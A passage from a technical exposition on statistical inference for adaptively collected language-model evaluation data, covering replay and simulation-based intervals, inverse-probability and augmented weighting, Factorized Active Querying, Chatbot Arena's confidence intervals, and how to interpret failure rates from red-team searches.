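Replaying the allocation rule treats the estimated gap between two arms as the real gap. Even when the true rates are equal, the simulated rule favors the arm with the higher measured rate. A larger budget doesn't fix this, because the estimated gap stays about as large as the noise that determines which arm the rule commits to.

With half the budget spent on exploration, a replay commits to the same arm as the real evaluation with average probability

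$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{2}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.67$$

in large samples. The correct figure is one half. In individual evaluations the probability can be much further off, so the distribution of the replayed estimates remains random and does not converge to the true one.

Cho and colleagues show that better estimates of the usual kind can't solve this. They set arm 1 to its true rate and estimate only the rate of arm 2. For the simulated and real distributions to match, the error in arm 2's rate must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$ for a budget of $T$ queries. The error of an ordinary average shrinks no faster than that, so even an estimate from $T$ independent queries of arm 2 alone would be too noisy. If that estimate were one standard error too high, the simulated rule would commit to arm 1 in 36% of replays instead of 50%.

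They measured the consequences in 10,000 simulated experiments of 5,000 queries each. Two arms had the same normal distribution of outcomes, and the rule spent a tenth of the budget on each before committing to one. Tests that plugged in the other arm's measured rate rejected the true value up to 12 percentage points more often than the nominal rate. Replay can therefore be worse than the ordinary interval, whose two-sided coverage is exact under this kind of rule when the arms are tied.

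An evaluator could instead simulate every plausible combination of rates for the other arms, and reject a value for one arm's rate only if it fails the test under every combination. The number of simulations quickly becomes impractical. With five arms, 100 possible rates for each of the other four and 200 simulations per combination, testing a single value for one arm takes 20 billion simulated evaluations.

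### Simulating with optimism

When Cho and colleagues test a candidate rate $\theta_0$ for one arm, they avoid this search by deliberately setting the other arms' rates too high.

1. Set the arm's simulated rate to $\theta_0$.
2. Set the rate of every other arm $a$ to

$$\hat p_a + \frac{\ln\ln N_a}{\sqrt{N_a}},$$

where $N_a$ is the arm's number of queries.

3. Simulate the evaluation many times with the original rule, and record the first arm's measured rate each time.
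4. Reject $\theta_0$ if the rate measured in the real evaluation lies in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the simulated rates.

The 95% interval contains every candidate that is not rejected. A one-sided upper bound is the highest candidate for which the real measured rate isn't in the lowest 5% of the simulated rates. Hansen's method for autoregressions uses the same idea, but this version deliberately shifts the estimates for the other arms upward instead of relying on their accuracy.

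The shift works because a rule designed to find failures sends fewer queries to an arm when the other arms fail more. With fewer queries, the simulated arm's measured rate varies more, which makes the test more conservative. The shift also shrinks to zero as the counts grow. A fixed shift would control errors too, but under explore-then-commit it could make the simulated spread $\sqrt3$ times too wide for the arm that fails more often.

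When the arms are tied and explore-then-commit uses half the budget for exploration, the simulated rule in large samples always commits to the other arm. The simulated spread is therefore that of an arm with only a quarter of the queries. Under the true distribution from the earlier analysis, an upper 95% bound based on this spread is too low in 4.9% of evaluations, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary bound. Two-sided coverage rises to 97.5%. The extra width mostly reduces how often intervals are too high, but it also brings the upper bound's error rate back to about the stated 5%.

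The additions are large for small samples. In the evaluation with 90 and 10 queries, the method raises role-play's rate from 20% to about 36% when testing translation, and translation's rate from 10% to about 36% when testing role-play. At 10,000 queries, the addition is 2.2 percentage points. The formula gives a negative number for an arm with two queries and is undefined for an arm with one, so it doesn't suit a bank of prompts with one or two runs each.

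Their theorem proves that the error rate is at most the nominal one in large samples under three designs:

- explore-then-commit with two arms and half the budget for exploration, including ties;
- UCB1 with any number of arms;
- rules that pick an arm uniformly at random with a fixed probability and otherwise almost always test the best arm, provided that only one arm is best.

The list does not include Thompson sampling with tied arms. The theorem also concerns fixed true rates, so it does not directly cover gaps that shrink as the budget grows. For explore-then-commit, the addition eventually exceeds any gap of a few standard errors, which suggests that near-ties cause no new problem.

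Cho and colleagues simulated three pass-or-fail arms with rates between 45% and 55%, using an upper-confidence-bound rule with some random picks. Their 90% intervals had similar coverage to those from two methods that weight the outcomes, and were up to 50% narrower for the worst arm. But they ran only 200 repetitions per setting, so the estimated coverage has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is too large to rule out a small shortfall.

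They also reanalyzed a survey experiment in which batched Thompson sampling assigned 1,000 people to different wordings of ballot measures. The intervals for the least popular wordings became up to 0.1 narrower, while some for the most popular became up to 0.059 wider. Computing an interval with 100 candidates and 100 simulations per candidate took 39 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is no obstacle for a few arms.

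The method gives intervals for one arm's rate or for the difference between two arms, but not for an average over categories. An evaluator with two categories can compute a 97.5% upper bound for each and average the two bounds. Both bounds hold in at least 95% of evaluations, so their average is a valid but conservative 95% upper bound for the average rate. With ten categories, each bound would need a level of 99.5%.

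### An interval for the average outcome of the procedure

Replay is easier to justify when the target quantity is the performance of the adaptive procedure itself. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, study the expected average outcome when a given rule runs for $T$ queries. In red-teaming, this is the expected share of a search strategy's attempts that succeed. In the two-category example it is 16.8%, compared with an unweighted average of 15%, because the rule sends an average of 68.3 queries to role-play and 31.7 to translation.

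Their method, Bandit Simulation for Inference, estimates the arms' rates, simulates the rule many times and takes the average outcome as its estimate. It then works out how errors in the rates affect that average. Let $f_T(p)$ be the expected average outcome when the arms have rates $p$. Its slope with respect to the rate of arm $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_T}{\partial p_a} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T E\left[\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}\left(1+\frac{Y_t-p_a}{p_a(1-p_a)}\sum_{s>t}Y_s\right)\right].$$

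The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of a higher rate on query $t$. The other term captures the effect on later outcomes, since an extra failure now can change which arms the rule tests next. The simulations supply both terms. If the rates were estimated from $n$ queries and $\hat\Sigma/n$ is the estimated covariance matrix of their errors, the 95% interval is

$$f_T(\hat p) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\nabla f_T(\hat p)^\top\,\hat\Sigma\,\nabla f_T(\hat p)}{n}}.$$

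This calculation requires $f_T$ to be smooth. With pass-or-fail outcomes it is, even if the rule switches arms abruptly after a single failure. $f_T$ averages over all possible histories, and the probability of each history is a product of selection probabilities and factors $p_a$ or $1-p_a$, so $f_T$ is a polynomial in the rates. The simulated rule can therefore be any program the evaluator can run.

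The interval above is valid in large samples if the rule that collected the data was fixed in advance or settles down reliably whatever the true rates are. For other adaptive rules, Praharaj and colleagues use weighted estimates of the rates, which generally require every arm to keep a minimum selection probability. Explore-then-commit and UCB1 have no such minimum. At the 95% level, the guaranteed interval is 25% wider for adaptive data with two pass-or-fail arms and 43% wider with three.

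The theorems also assume that $T$ stays fixed while the data used to estimate the rates grow. If $T$ equals the amount of that data, a tie still causes error, because $f_T$ bends sharply over a gap comparable to the estimation error. By a rough calculation for explore-then-commit with half the budget spent on exploration, the estimate at a tie is too high by about a quarter of a standard error, which is at least the cautious direction for a failure rate.

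In 1,000 repetitions of a simulation with three arms whose true rates were 35%, 50% and 60%, they estimated the average outcome of 500 queries under Thompson sampling. Their 90% intervals had reliable coverage even without the extra width, while standard methods' coverage was often well below 90%. They also used 250 responses from a simulation of a Ugandan phone survey, assigned uniformly at random, to predict how Thompson sampling would have performed, and coverage was again accurate. An evaluator could likewise use results from a fixed test plan to estimate how often an adaptive attacker would succeed, without running the attacker.

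### What the evaluator has to supply

To rerun the allocation rule exactly, the evaluator must keep its code and settings, including the batch size, tie-breaking method, stopping rule and any changes made during the evaluation. If a person chose the next prompts by intuition, there is no rule to rerun. Simulated zeros and ones are also not enough to rerun an attacker model that writes new prompts based on the tested model's answers. The evaluator would have to simulate the text of those answers too, and would need outcome distributions for prompts that the real evaluation never tried.

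The other requirement is a plausible outcome distribution for every arm. If translation had no failures in its ten queries, plain replay would again give a zero-width interval, and the slope formula in Bandit Simulation for Inference would divide by zero.

Testing candidate rates avoids this problem for the arm being tested. Suppose role-play still has 18 failures in 90 queries. The evaluator simulates how often translation would end with no failures at each candidate failure rate. The highest rate not rejected is about 26%, almost the same as the exact bound for ten queries under a fixed plan. However, the simulated outcomes must be zeros and ones. The normal-noise version of Cho and colleagues' method takes its variance from the observed outcomes, so after ten passes the variance is zero and the method would reject every positive rate.

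When many prompts are tested only a few times, unobserved failures can also make the bias correction too small. In the earlier bank of 1,000 prompts with extra runs after a disagreement, the average of the prompt rates was 4.2% instead of the true 10%. A replay assigns a failure rate of zero to the roughly 810 prompts that passed both runs, so they never produce a disagreement. Only the 180 prompts with ten runs contribute to the simulated bias of −1.2 points. The corrected estimate is 5.4%, still little more than half the true rate.

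## Weighting results by recorded selection probabilities

Replay simulates failures at estimated rates, so its bias correction is only as accurate as those estimates. If the allocation rule picks arms at random with known probabilities, the evaluator can remove the bias without estimating failure rates first. The evaluator divides each outcome by its selection probability, which is the rule's probability of choosing that arm given the history. This gives more weight to results that the rule was unlikely to collect.

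### A two-query example

Suppose an evaluator has two queries to estimate the failure rate of role-play prompts, which is truly 20%. The first query is a role-play prompt, and the second is either another role-play prompt or a translated prompt. The probability that the second is a role-play prompt is 0.9 if the model fails on the first query and 0.1 if it passes.

The weighted estimate always divides by two, the total number of queries. The first outcome has a weight of 1 because its selection probability was 1. If the second query is a role-play prompt, a failure counts as 1/0.9 or 1/0.1, depending on the prompt's selection probability. A translated prompt counts as zero.

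| First answer | Share of evaluations | Plain average, expected | Weighted estimate, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Pass | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| All evaluations | 100% | 13.6% | 20% |

After a pass, the rule returns to role-play with probability 0.1, and the model then fails with probability 0.2. Each such failure is weighted by 1/0.1 = 10, so the second query contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 on average, which is the true failure rate. After a failure, the rule returns to role-play with probability 0.9, so the average contribution is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9, which is also 0.2.

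For arm $a$ and a budget of $T$ queries, the inverse-probability estimator is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}\,Y_t}{e_t(a)},$$

where $e_t(a)$ is the probability, given the history, that query $t$ goes to arm $a$. Every term has expected value $p_a$ whatever happened before. The fixed denominator $T$ avoids the bias that Hadad and colleagues traced to an arm's random query count.

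The weighted estimate is correct on average, but with only two queries, a single estimate can be far from the true failure rate. In 1.6% of evaluations, the first answer passes, the rule still selects role-play for the second query, and the second answer fails. The weighted estimate is then (0 + 10)/2 = 5, a failure rate of 500%.

### Starting from a prediction

The augmented estimator reduces this noise by weighting only the difference between an outcome and a prediction. Let $\hat m_t(a)$ be a guess at arm $a$'s failure rate that uses only results from before query $t$. The term for query $t$ becomes

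$$\hat m_t(a) + \frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=a\}}{e_t(a)}\,\bigl(Y_t-\hat m_t(a)\bigr).$$

Its expected value is still $p_a$, even if the guess is badly wrong. The guess affects only the variance, which is

$$\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{e_t(a)} + \frac{1-e_t(a)}{e_t(a)}\,\bigl(p_a-\hat m_t(a)\bigr)^2$$

given the history. Setting the guess to zero gives back the plain inverse-probability term. For an arm that fails 90% of the time and has a selection probability of 0.1, a perfect guess reduces the variance from 8.19 to 0.90. If the arm fails 1% of the time, the reduction is only from 0.0999 to 0.0990, because zero was already a good guess. A single predicted rate for a whole category is therefore little help with rare failures. Predictions for individual prompts can help much more if they identify the prompts that will fail.

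For the unweighted average of $K$ categories, each query yields one number:

$$\phi_t = \frac1K\sum_a\hat m_t(a) + \frac{Y_t-\hat m_t(A_t)}{K\,e_t(A_t)}.$$

Suppose the guessed failure rates are 20% for role-play and 10% for translation, and the rule picks translation with probability 0.1. A translation failure gives $\phi_t = 0.15 + 0.9/0.2 = 4.65$, and a translation pass gives −0.35. A role-play failure gives 0.59, and a role-play pass gives 0.04. If the guesses are correct, these four values average 0.15 when weighted by their probabilities. The estimate is the plain average of the $\phi_t$ over all queries.

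### Resampling the weighted terms

To bootstrap this estimate, the evaluator draws $T$ of the numbers $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_T$ with replacement, averages them and repeats. The numbers aren't independent, because each selection probability depends on earlier outcomes. The resampled averages still have the right spread in large samples if the average conditional variance of the numbers converges to a positive constant and the selection probabilities stay above some positive minimum. This follows from standard martingale theorems.

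1. Given the history, every $\phi_t$ has the same expected value $\theta$. The errors $\phi_t-\theta$ are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Raw outcomes lack this property, because their expected value changes with the arm.
2. Let $V_t$ be the variance of $\phi_t$ given the history. If the average of the $V_t$ tends to a constant $\sigma_\phi^2$, and the minimum probability keeps any single term from dominating, a martingale central limit theorem applies. The error of the estimate is then approximately normal with variance $\sigma_\phi^2/T$.
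3. The squared error $(\phi_t-\theta)^2$ differs from $V_t$ by an amount that averages zero given the history. These differences cancel over many queries, so the observed variance of the terms also tends to $\sigma_\phi^2$.
4. The bootstrap draws independently from a list of bounded numbers with that variance. Its averages are therefore approximately normal with variance $\sigma_\phi^2/T$, the same as the real error.

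The bootstrap interval therefore approaches the normal interval again, which is valid here. Wu and colleagues suggest bootstrapping such terms to improve intervals when the budget is small, but they leave this to future work, so their experiments don't measure the bootstrap interval's coverage.

With accurate guesses, the conditional variance for an average of $K$ categories is

$$V_t = \frac1{K^2}\sum_a\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{e_t(a)}.$$

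In an example with two categories that have the same failure rate $p$, the rule picks each with probability 0.5 for the first half of the budget, then picks the leader with probability 0.9. With $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$, $V_t$ is $\sigma^2$ in the first half and $2.78\sigma^2$ in the second, whichever category leads. The average of $V_t$ therefore converges to a constant, even though the query counts depend on which category leads. In large samples, the 95% upper bound from the weighted terms fails in 5% of evaluations. The ordinary upper bound, from averaging the two measured rates, fails in about 7.5%, by the same kind of calculation as for explore-then-commit. Weighting makes the interval about 26% wider.

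### When the conditional variance does not settle

This symmetry doesn't help the estimate for a single category. Its conditional variance in the second half is $\sigma^2/0.9$ if the category leads and $\sigma^2/0.1$ if it trails. When the true means are tied, the category is equally likely to lead or trail at any budget. Hadad and colleagues show that the inverse-probability estimate is then a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution. It is unbiased, but its tails are too heavy for a normal interval.

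Their solution gives each term an additional weight $h_t$, which may depend only on the history:

$$\hat p_a^{\,h} = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t},$$

where $\hat\Gamma_t$ is the augmented term for arm $a$. The conditional variance of $h_t\hat\Gamma_t$ is about $h_t^2\sigma^2/e_t(a)$. Setting $h_t=\sqrt{e_t(a)}$ makes this the same for every query, so the total is no longer random. The estimate still has a different standard error when the category leads than when it trails, but dividing the error by that standard error now gives a standard normal in large samples. The table gives the standard errors in the tied example, in units of $\sigma/\sqrt T$ and with accurate guesses.

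| Estimate of one category's rate | Category leads | Category trails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1.20 | 1.83 |
| Weighted, all $h_t$ equal | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| Weighted, $h_t=\sqrt{e_t(a)}$ | 1.21 | 1.95 |

The square-root weights recover most of the lost precision by reducing the influence of terms with small selection probabilities. They also reintroduce a small bias because $\sum_t h_t$ is random, but this bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the budget grows. An evaluator can bootstrap this version by resampling the pairs $(h_t, \hat\Gamma_t)$ and recomputing the ratio.

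Hadad and colleagues also propose a less wasteful choice. They treat the total variance as a fixed budget and decide at each query what fraction $\lambda_t$ of the remaining budget to spend. Square-root weights correspond to $\lambda_t = 1/(T-t+1)$, an equal share for every query. Their "two-point" scheme uses

$$\lambda_t = e_t\,\frac{1}{T-t+1} + (1-e_t)\,\frac{t^{-\alpha}}{t^{-\alpha}+\frac{T^{1-\alpha}-t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}}.$$

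The two parts correspond to two possible futures. In one, the rule favors the arm for the rest of the evaluation. In the other, the arm's selection probability falls as fast as a minimum proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$ allows, so it is better to allocate more of the variance early, while the arm still gets queries. Under Thompson sampling, $e_t$ is the current probability that the arm is the best one, so it is a natural way to weight the two futures.

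The theorem requires selection probabilities to fall no faster than $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, which excludes the most aggressive bandit rules. Hadad and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 queries with three arms, Thompson sampling and a minimum selection probability of $t^{-0.7}/3$. When the arms were equal or nearly so, ordinary intervals contained the true value far less often than their nominal rate. Both adaptive weighting schemes had roughly correct coverage, and the two-point scheme gave narrower intervals. When the arms differed clearly, the ordinary average was often the more accurate point estimate.

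The worst arm received only about 50 of the 100,000 queries in the simulations with large differences, which was enough because the noise was uniform between −1 and 1. If failures are rare, 50 queries may well include none, and no choice of weights can correct for that.

Hadad and colleagues' theorem for comparing two separately weighted arms requires the ratio of the arms' estimated variances to converge. In the tied example, this ratio is instead about 2.6 or its inverse, depending on which category leads. Hadad and colleagues note that scoring the difference directly avoids this requirement. For an average over categories, the evaluator can likewise weight the combined terms $\phi_t$.

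### Factorized Active Querying

On a large benchmark, each arm is a single question, and most questions are never queried. Factorized Active Querying, the adaptive method of Wu and colleagues, uses the augmented estimator in this setting to estimate the mean of the fixed results in a bank of $N$ questions. Wu and colleagues record correct answers as 1, but the method is the same if failures are recorded as 1 instead.

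The predictions come from earlier models' results on the same bank. A factor model represents each earlier model by a vector $u$ and each question by a vector $v$, and sets the probability that the model scores 1 on the question to the logistic function of $u^\top v$. A new model's vector starts as the average of the earlier models' vectors. The evaluation then repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

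1. Use the current vector to predict $\hat p_j$ for every question $j$.
2. Give every question a selection probability $q_t(j)$ and draw one question, $I_t$.
3. Send it to the new model, observe $z_{I_t}$ and compute

$$\phi_t = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\hat p_j + \frac{z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)}.$$

4. Update the new model's vector.

Early on, the rule favors questions whose answers would be most informative about the average. Later it favors questions with uncertain results, in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$, which would minimize the variance if the predictions were exactly right. The rule always spreads a share $\tau$ of the probability, 5% by default, evenly over the bank, so $q_t(j)$ is never below $\tau/N$.

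The average of the $\phi_t$ is unbiased at every budget, even if the factor model is wrong. To justify the interval, Wu and colleagues prove a central limit theorem as the budget and the bank grow. The theorem requires that the average conditional variance converge and that no single term dominate. A further mild condition makes their variance estimate accurate. The even share $\tau$ guarantees all of these conditions except the convergence of the variance. They argue that the variance should converge because the new model's vector does, which is plausible but not proved.

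The interval has no useful guarantee at a finite budget. They calculate that a simple inequality valid at any sample size would give a margin of ±157 percentage points for 1,200 queries and $\tau=0.05$.

The method belongs to active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024. In the sequential version that Wu and colleagues describe, items arrive in a fixed order and the evaluator decides at random whether to label each one, with a higher probability of labeling items whose predictions are uncertain. The evaluator can't go back to a skipped item and meets the budget only on average. With Factorized Active Querying, the evaluator can pick any question at any time and uses exactly the planned number of queries.

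### Why the questions are drawn with replacement

Repeating a question seems wasteful, especially when its result is fixed. With uniform draws, only about 1% of queries would be repeats at a budget of 2.5% of the question bank, but about 12% at a budget of 25%. The obvious shortcut to avoid repeats is to set the selection probability of every question already asked to zero, rescale the others to sum to one, and leave the estimator unchanged.

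The method breaks when the recorded $q_t$ is not the probability with which the rule drew the question. Take a bank of two questions, one that always fails and one that always passes, with recorded probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and predictions of zero. If the evaluator asks both, the failing question contributes 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 and the passing question contributes zero. The estimated failure rate is the average of the two, which is always 31%, even though the evaluator has seen every result in the bank and the true rate is 50%.

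On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Wu and colleagues found that this shortcut caused substantial undercoverage at moderate and large budgets and hardly improved accuracy. They therefore recommend drawing with replacement.

Sampling without replacement can work if the estimator also changes. The evaluator can combine the known results of questions already asked, predictions for the remaining ones, and a correction that divides by the selection probability actually used. Each term then has the right expected value again. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) compares the budgets that versions with and without replacement need to reach the same interval width, so the choice of sampling scheme can no longer rest on *Efficient Evaluation* alone. *CELEUS* (2026) also samples adaptively without replacement and, like *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), provides intervals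 that allow stopping at any time.

When a model's answers are random, selecting the same question more than once is useful. If the evaluator queries the model again each time, the confidence interval includes the randomness of the answers. Reusing a stored answer leaves that randomness out.

### Measured coverage and savings

Wu and colleagues tested the method on results for about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They ordered the models by release date, used the first half as historical data and evaluated each model in the second half 100 times. They used two question banks, MMLU-Pro and a set of 9,574 questions from five benchmarks. Budgets ranged from 2.5% to 25% of the questions in a bank.

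With complete histories, coverage of the 95% intervals was close to 95%, falling short by less than one point at the smallest budgets. Coverage didn't vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. The savings over uniform sampling were at least about fourfold at every budget. The fivefold figure comes from MMLU-Pro, where 1,500 queries were equivalent to about 7,500 uniformly sampled ones. The advantage was 1.8- to 2.4-fold over the strongest alternative, which Wu and colleagues chose with hindsight for each budget.

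Better predictions increase the savings but mostly don't affect coverage. At a budget of 7.5% on the combined bank, the gain over uniform sampling was a factor of 2.6 for the quarter of models with the worst initial predictions and 5.4 for the quarter with the best. Coverage was between 94.6% and 94.8% in all four quarters. Randomly flipping 5% of the historical results made little difference. With only 0.1% of the history, the advantage over the best alternative was small, and it disappeared at the two largest budgets. Without history or other predictive information, the method can't be expected to beat uniform sampling. Tuning it also takes extra queries on other models.

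Active inference with the same predictions and a fixed question order gave wider intervals than the new method at budgets below about 10% of the bank, but narrower ones at larger budgets. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to repeated questions and partly to large weights on questions that the rule scored as uninformative.

Those large weights matter more for a safety evaluation. Suppose a bank of 10,000 harmful requests contains 100 that the tested model fails on, and the factor model confidently predicts a pass on all of them. The rule then selects each of these 100 almost only through the even share, with probability 0.05/10,000 per query. An evaluation of 1,200 queries finds 0.6 of these failures on average and has a 55% chance of finding none. When it finds none, the estimate omits one percentage point of failures, and neither the normal interval nor a bootstrap of the terms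 reveals this omission. Each failure it does find adds about 1.7 percentage points to the estimate.

The estimate is still unbiased, but its distribution is so skewed that an upper bound could fall below the true value far too often. Uniform sampling would find 12 of the 100 on average. An evaluator who worries about failures that earlier models didn't have should therefore set $\tau$ much higher than 5%, though this gives up most of the savings. The reported coverage is for two-sided intervals on ordinary benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether an upper bound would be reliable here.

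### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. Each pair of models is an arm, and the votes determine a leaderboard. The site opened in April 2023, and its method for computing confidence intervals has changed several times since.

The first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the votes. To make the ratings stable, the organizers computed them for 1,000 random orderings, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) calls a "bootstrap-like technique". They also used the spread of those 1,000 ratings as a confidence interval. These intervals were too wide because they described a rating from a single ordering, not the published rating. The organizers then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the order of the votes and treats the probability that one model beats another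 as a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, with more votes going to closely matched pairs. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its interval:

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}},$$

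where $n_a$ is the number of votes on pair $a$ and $\hat\Sigma_a$ is an estimated variance. At equal variance, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as a pair with 400.

They divide each vote by the probability of selecting its pair, both when estimating win rates and when fitting the scores. The scores need this weighting because the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation, so the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs supply most of the data, as with the straight line fitted to prompt length. With the weights, the target is the set of scores that best fits an even mix of all pairs. Their normal-approximation intervals require every pair's selection probability to stay above a positive minimum and to converge over time.

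In simulations based on 213,576 real votes, random selection needed 54% more votes than active selection to estimate the win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores, which the leaderboard ranks by.

Chiang and colleagues also compared two kinds of interval for the scores: the pivot bootstrap, which is the basic interval from earlier, and an interval based on "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid when the fitted model is wrong. In simulations with known scores, the two had almost the same coverage and width. When they replayed the real votes, the sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, which is why they chose them. In theory, the two methods should agree because they estimate the same variance. Their agreement isn't evidence that either is valid under active selection, which Chiang and colleagues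 examined in a separate experiment on precision.

The live site apparently kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that a closed-form calculation based on the central limit theorem had replaced it. Arena called the bootstrap "statistically sound" but computationally intensive, and did not cite any failure on adaptively collected votes as a reason for the change. It also reported that the old and new intervals agreed very closely. The company, then called LMArena, later published the code as Arena-Rank, which is more than 30 times faster than its predecessor. The closed-form intervals account for only part of that speedup, and a new numerical library and other changes account for the rest.

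The same update weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, because new models have few votes and retired models can't get more. This made the intervals wider. Because the weights use observed frequencies rather than recorded selection probabilities, they correct the mix of pairs but not the effect of adaptive allocation. If a pair has $n_a$ votes and each counts $1/n_a$, the result is the pair's ordinary average, which keeps its bias if earlier votes influenced $n_a$.

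That difference should matter little at present, because the site no longer relies mainly on active selection. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The policy says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets these probabilities. This is exactly true of win rates weighted by the actual probabilities, but only a large-sample approximation for frequency weights and fitted scores.

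### Where weighting is unavailable or too noisy

Dividing by selection probabilities can't correct the results of many allocation rules. Apart from ties, upper-confidence-bound, greedy and explore-then-commit rules choose the next arm with certainty, so every selection probability is 1 or 0. Dividing a result by 1 leaves it unchanged, and no weight can make up for an arm that had no chance of being selected. Hadad and colleagues mention a proposal to estimate the probabilities from past selection frequencies and impose a minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a normal distribution.

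The evaluator can instead add randomness to the rule in advance. In the earlier bank of 1,000 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, prompts whose first two runs disagreed got eight more runs. Suppose a random tenth of the other prompts also get eight more runs, and their new results count ten times. If the estimate uses only the new runs, the 180 prompts with disagreement contribute 18 expected failures and the 82 randomly chosen ones contribute 82 × 10 × 0.1 = 82. The estimate therefore averages 10%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Giving each of the 820 prompts without disagreement one new run, as in the two-stage method, lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points and takes only slightly more queries. Weighting is therefore most useful when the budget doesn't cover even one new run of every prompt.

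Missing records are another obstacle. The evaluator needs the probability of each choice at the time the rule made it, and the adaptive weights for an arm also require that arm's probability at queries that went to other arms. Thompson sampling draws an arm without computing these probabilities, but the evaluator can compute them afterward from the stored history and the code. Later steps can make the recorded probabilities wrong, for example if the software discards near-duplicate prompts after selection. When a person or an attacker model writes new prompts freely, nobody knows the probability of a particular prompt. The evaluator can at best weight by the probability of a random choice made beforehand, such as the choice of attack style.

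Even with perfect records, very small probabilities can make the estimate too noisy to be useful. Suppose two categories both fail 10% of the time, and a budget of 1,000 queries is split evenly between them for the first half and 99 to 1 in favor of the leader for the second. The ordinary average of the two rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Weighting the terms $\phi_t$ equally raises it to 3.4 points, because half of the weight falls on a period in which one category received about five queries. Weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{V_t}$ bring it down to 1.6 points. Some analysts cap the weights instead, but treating a probability of 1% as 5% gives failures in the rarely sampled category a fifth of their correct weight, so without a prediction term the estimated failure rate is too low.

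## Which failure rate a red-team interval describes

Weighting can make the results reflect a chosen mix of categories, but the evaluator has to choose the mix first, and red-team reports often don't specify one. Suppose a search sends 3,000 prompts across 20 categories, with more going to the categories where the model fails, and records 600 failures. The ratio of failures to prompts is 20%, which a reader could take as an estimate of any of four quantities.

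| Target quantity | What a repetition would draw again | Can a bootstrap of the log address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate over a fixed mix of prompts | Prompts from the mix and the model's answers | Yes, with data from every part of the mix and a suitable allocation rule or weights |
| Success rate of the search | The whole search | Only with a rule that a computer can replay, or with several independent searches |
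| Failure rate of the worst category found | The search, the choice of category and the answers | Not from pooled data, but a fresh sample works |
| Worst rate over all prompts, tested or not | Prompts, including kinds that nobody has tried | No |

### The rate over a fixed mix

For a fixed mix, the evaluator weights each category's failure rate by its share of the mix. The pooled 20% gives extra weight to the categories that the search sampled more heavily. A bootstrap interval for the fixed mix can be valid if the search covered every part of the mix and either the allocation rule was stable or the selection probabilities were recorded.

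*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker program that writes its own prompts shows where and how a model fails, but doesn't give the probability of failure under any independent mix of prompts. The paper's method instead defines the mix first and searches within it. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe answers, generates variants whose answers are at least as severe, and repeats. If two rounds each keep the top tenth and 30% of the last set crosses the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

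Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they warn against treating the results as failure rates in deployment. Resampling individual records from such a search would also probably understate the error, because many of the prompts are variants of one another.

### The success rate of the search

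A developer may want to know how often a given search would break the model. Bandit Simulation for Inference can estimate the share of attempts that succeed if the search is a program that chooses among fixed arms. Often, though, the developer wants to know whether a whole campaign would find any failure.

Kaur argues that the unit of observation for that target is the campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answers, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

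Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 prompts each find no failures. Treating the 500 prompts as independent draws gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but the prompts don't come from a fixed distribution, so there is no single failure rate to bound. Treating each campaign as one trial gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the chance that another campaign finds a failure. A bootstrap interval for that chance should resample whole campaigns. With only one campaign, every resample is identical, as it was when all the programming tasks came from one repository.

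The success rate is also specific to the search procedure that produced it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red-team results can depend strongly on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

### The worst category found

Reports often single out the category with the highest measured failure rate. That rate is too high on average because the category usually had some bad luck, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in each of 20 categories, and each category gets 100 queries. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 averages about 15.6%.

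The evaluator now sends the apparent worst category $r$ times as many follow-up queries as it had at first, and pools all its data. Let $M$ be the largest of the 20 standardized errors from the initial queries, and $W$ the standardized error of the follow-up. In large samples, $W$ is a standard normal variable independent of $M$, and the standardized error of the pooled rate is

$$\frac{M+\sqrt r\,W}{\sqrt{1+r}}.$$

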